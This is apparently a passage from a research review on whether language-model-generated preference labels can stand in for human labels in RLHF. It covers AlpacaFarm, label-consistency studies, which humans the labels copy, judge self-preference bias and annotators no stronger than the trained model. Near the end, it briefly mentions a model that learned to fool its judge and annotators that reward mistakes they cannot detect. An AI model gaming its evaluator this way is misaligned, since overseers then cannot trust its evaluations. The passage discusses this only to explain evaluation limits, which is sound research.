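Xu and colleagues reversed the quarter of labels that conflicted with the general pattern, whereas AlpacaFarm flipped labels at random. The reversals made the labels more consistent, and the trained model's win rate rose by 4.7 points. This supports the idea that inconsistency lowers performance, and the relabeling didn't introduce another model's preferences. But the judge was a language model, and people might not have seen the same improvement.

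*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) smoothed human labels in a similar way. It trained a 125-million-parameter model on part of HH-RLHF's human labels and had that model label the rest. Models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters trained on its labels did as well as or better than models trained on the human labels for the same pairs. In one test, its labels also beat those of a prompted GPT-4. Most of the scores came from a gold reward model, and no people rated the results. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 prompts, and the two label sources came out about even.

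People judged the answers in one 2026 study, and the result depended on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* replaced the original HH-RLHF labels with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Across 250 pairs of answers, people preferred the model trained on the probe's labels when the training method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, but not when it was DPO, where the model trained on the original labels did better. The paper describes DPO as more sensitive to label noise. The 250 pairs were spread over six comparisons, so small differences could be chance.

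Human effort seems to help more when it goes into checking labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) built reward models from preference data with different kinds of filtering. Human curation gave the largest improvement, 2.3 points over the starting reward model. Showing the labeling model similar examples that people had already checked added 0.9 points. These scores are for reward models, so they don't show how well language models trained with those reward models would perform.

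A survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that model feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue, but warns that a model judge's bias or overconfidence can distort the training objective. These studies support AlpacaFarm's finding that consistent model labels can train a useful model. But none of them used a noisy annotator pool like AlpacaFarm's, so they don't test whether noisier, more faithful labels would have done worse.

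### Which humans the labels copy

Whether simulated labels are as good as human labels can depend on which people gave the human labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, in which trained in-house experts and outside raters hired from the general public judged the same 209 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%.

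An annotator built mainly on GPT-4 then judged 85 pairs. It matched the experts on 64% of them and the outside raters on 44%. Because the selection favored pairs on which the two human groups disagreed, these figures don't measure how often GPT-4 agrees with people in general and can't be compared with the 70%.

The gap between the two figures is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 85 pairs. The experts disagreed with both GPT-4 and the outside raters on 9% of the pairs, so GPT-4 can have agreed with the outside raters but not the experts on at most 9%. It must then have agreed with the experts but not the outside raters on 20% to 29%.

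A simulator built on GPT-4 may therefore copy trained experts better than it copies the public. That could be an advantage for a developer whose users share the experts' preferences, but it's a fault in a simulator of ordinary crowdworkers. The same GPT-4 labels could also look better or worse than human labels depending on who supplied the human labels and who judged the trained models.

In AlpacaFarm, the same group of crowdworkers labeled the training data and rated the trained models' outputs. The model trained on their labels had learned its raters' preferences, while the model trained on GPT-4's labels had not. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from existing datasets and recruited evaluators separately, which may be one reason human labels had no advantage in their study.

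*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) gives some idea of how large this effect can be, although it used language models in place of people throughout. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human rater. A smaller model, altered to favor longer summaries, supplied cheap labels that agreed with Haiku's 63% of the time. The study trained one DPO model on Haiku's labels alone and another on a mixture of the smaller model's labels and only 20% of Haiku's. Haiku and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that had supplied no labels, then judged the two models' summaries.

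| Training labels | Win rate judged by Haiku | Win rate judged by GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| All from Haiku | 81.6% | 77.2% |
| 20% from Haiku, 80% from the biased model | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| Difference | 9.8 points | 5.2 points |

The advantage of Haiku's labels was nearly twice as large when Haiku was also the judge. On dialogue, the advantage was 7.5 points with Haiku as judge and 5.2 with GPT-6 Luna, though this gap is within the margin of error. If people also favor models trained on their own labels, part of the 5-point lead for human labels in AlpacaFarm came from using the same crowd to label the training data and judge the outputs. Having a separate group of raters judge the outputs could have tested this.

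The same paper proposes a way to correct a cheap model's labels toward the preferences of a chosen group. A trusted source and the cheap model both label a small set of pairs, and training uses their disagreements to estimate and subtract the cheap model's bias. In the summarization experiment, this raised the mixed-label model's win rate from 71.8% to 74.6% with Haiku as judge, and from 71.9% to 74.1% with GPT-6 Luna. The method corrects toward the preferences of whichever group supplies the trusted labels, so a developer still has to decide whose preferences the model should learn.

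### When the annotator is no stronger than the trained model

AlpacaFarm assumes access to an "oracle" language model much more powerful than the models under study. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that a team building a state-of-the-art model won't have one, and they suggest studying what happens when the same model both supplies the labels and learns from them.

The assumption was only partly true in AlpacaFarm. Four of the 13 annotators ran on Davinci003, which Dubois and colleagues chose as the reference model partly because it performed about as well as the models they were training. Human raters preferred the best of those models to Davinci003 on 55% of instructions. GPT-4, whose labels trained the model that people liked better, was clearly stronger, and human raters preferred it to Davinci003 on about 70% of instructions.

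An annotator that is only as strong as the model being trained can still provide useful labels, perhaps because comparing two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Lee and colleagues repeated their summarization experiment with a labeler the same size as the trained model. People preferred the trained model to the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the labeler was much larger. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the annotator was the initial model itself. The annotator scored answers from 1 to 10 during training, with no preference labels or reward model, and people preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. Tao and Li's 125-million-parameter labeler was about a hundredth the size of the largest model it helped train, but it had learned the task from human labels.

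The annotator model's strength did affect results in one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons. On TL;DR, training on labels from GPT-4o mini gave a win rate of 56.4%, compared with 59.2% for labels from the larger GPT-4o.

Improving on the starting model is also an easier goal than simulating people. Lee and colleagues did not test whether labels from an annotator only as strong as the starting model would rank training methods as human labels do, or produce a decline at the same point. They found that smaller labelers more strongly favored one position in the pair. AlpacaFarm shuffles the order of each pair, which would turn that bias into random errors, so a pool of weaker models would be noisier than the original pool even before any labels were flipped.

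The assumption fails most seriously when the trained model makes mistakes that the annotator can't detect, such as a wrong proof or an invented historical detail. The annotator's labels may then reward these mistakes, and its ratings of the finished model will miss them too. The model that learned to fool its judge, described earlier, is an extreme case.

A simulated annotator's ability relative to the human raters matters as much as its ability relative to the trained model. It could be far stronger than a small model and still lack the specialist knowledge of a company's own raters. Xu and colleagues argue that the examples a model judge finds hard are often the most important ones when adapting a model to a specialized task. Agreement measured on the SFT model's responses may not reveal this problem, so a team without a stronger annotator should also compare the annotator's labels with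 human labels on answers from late in training.
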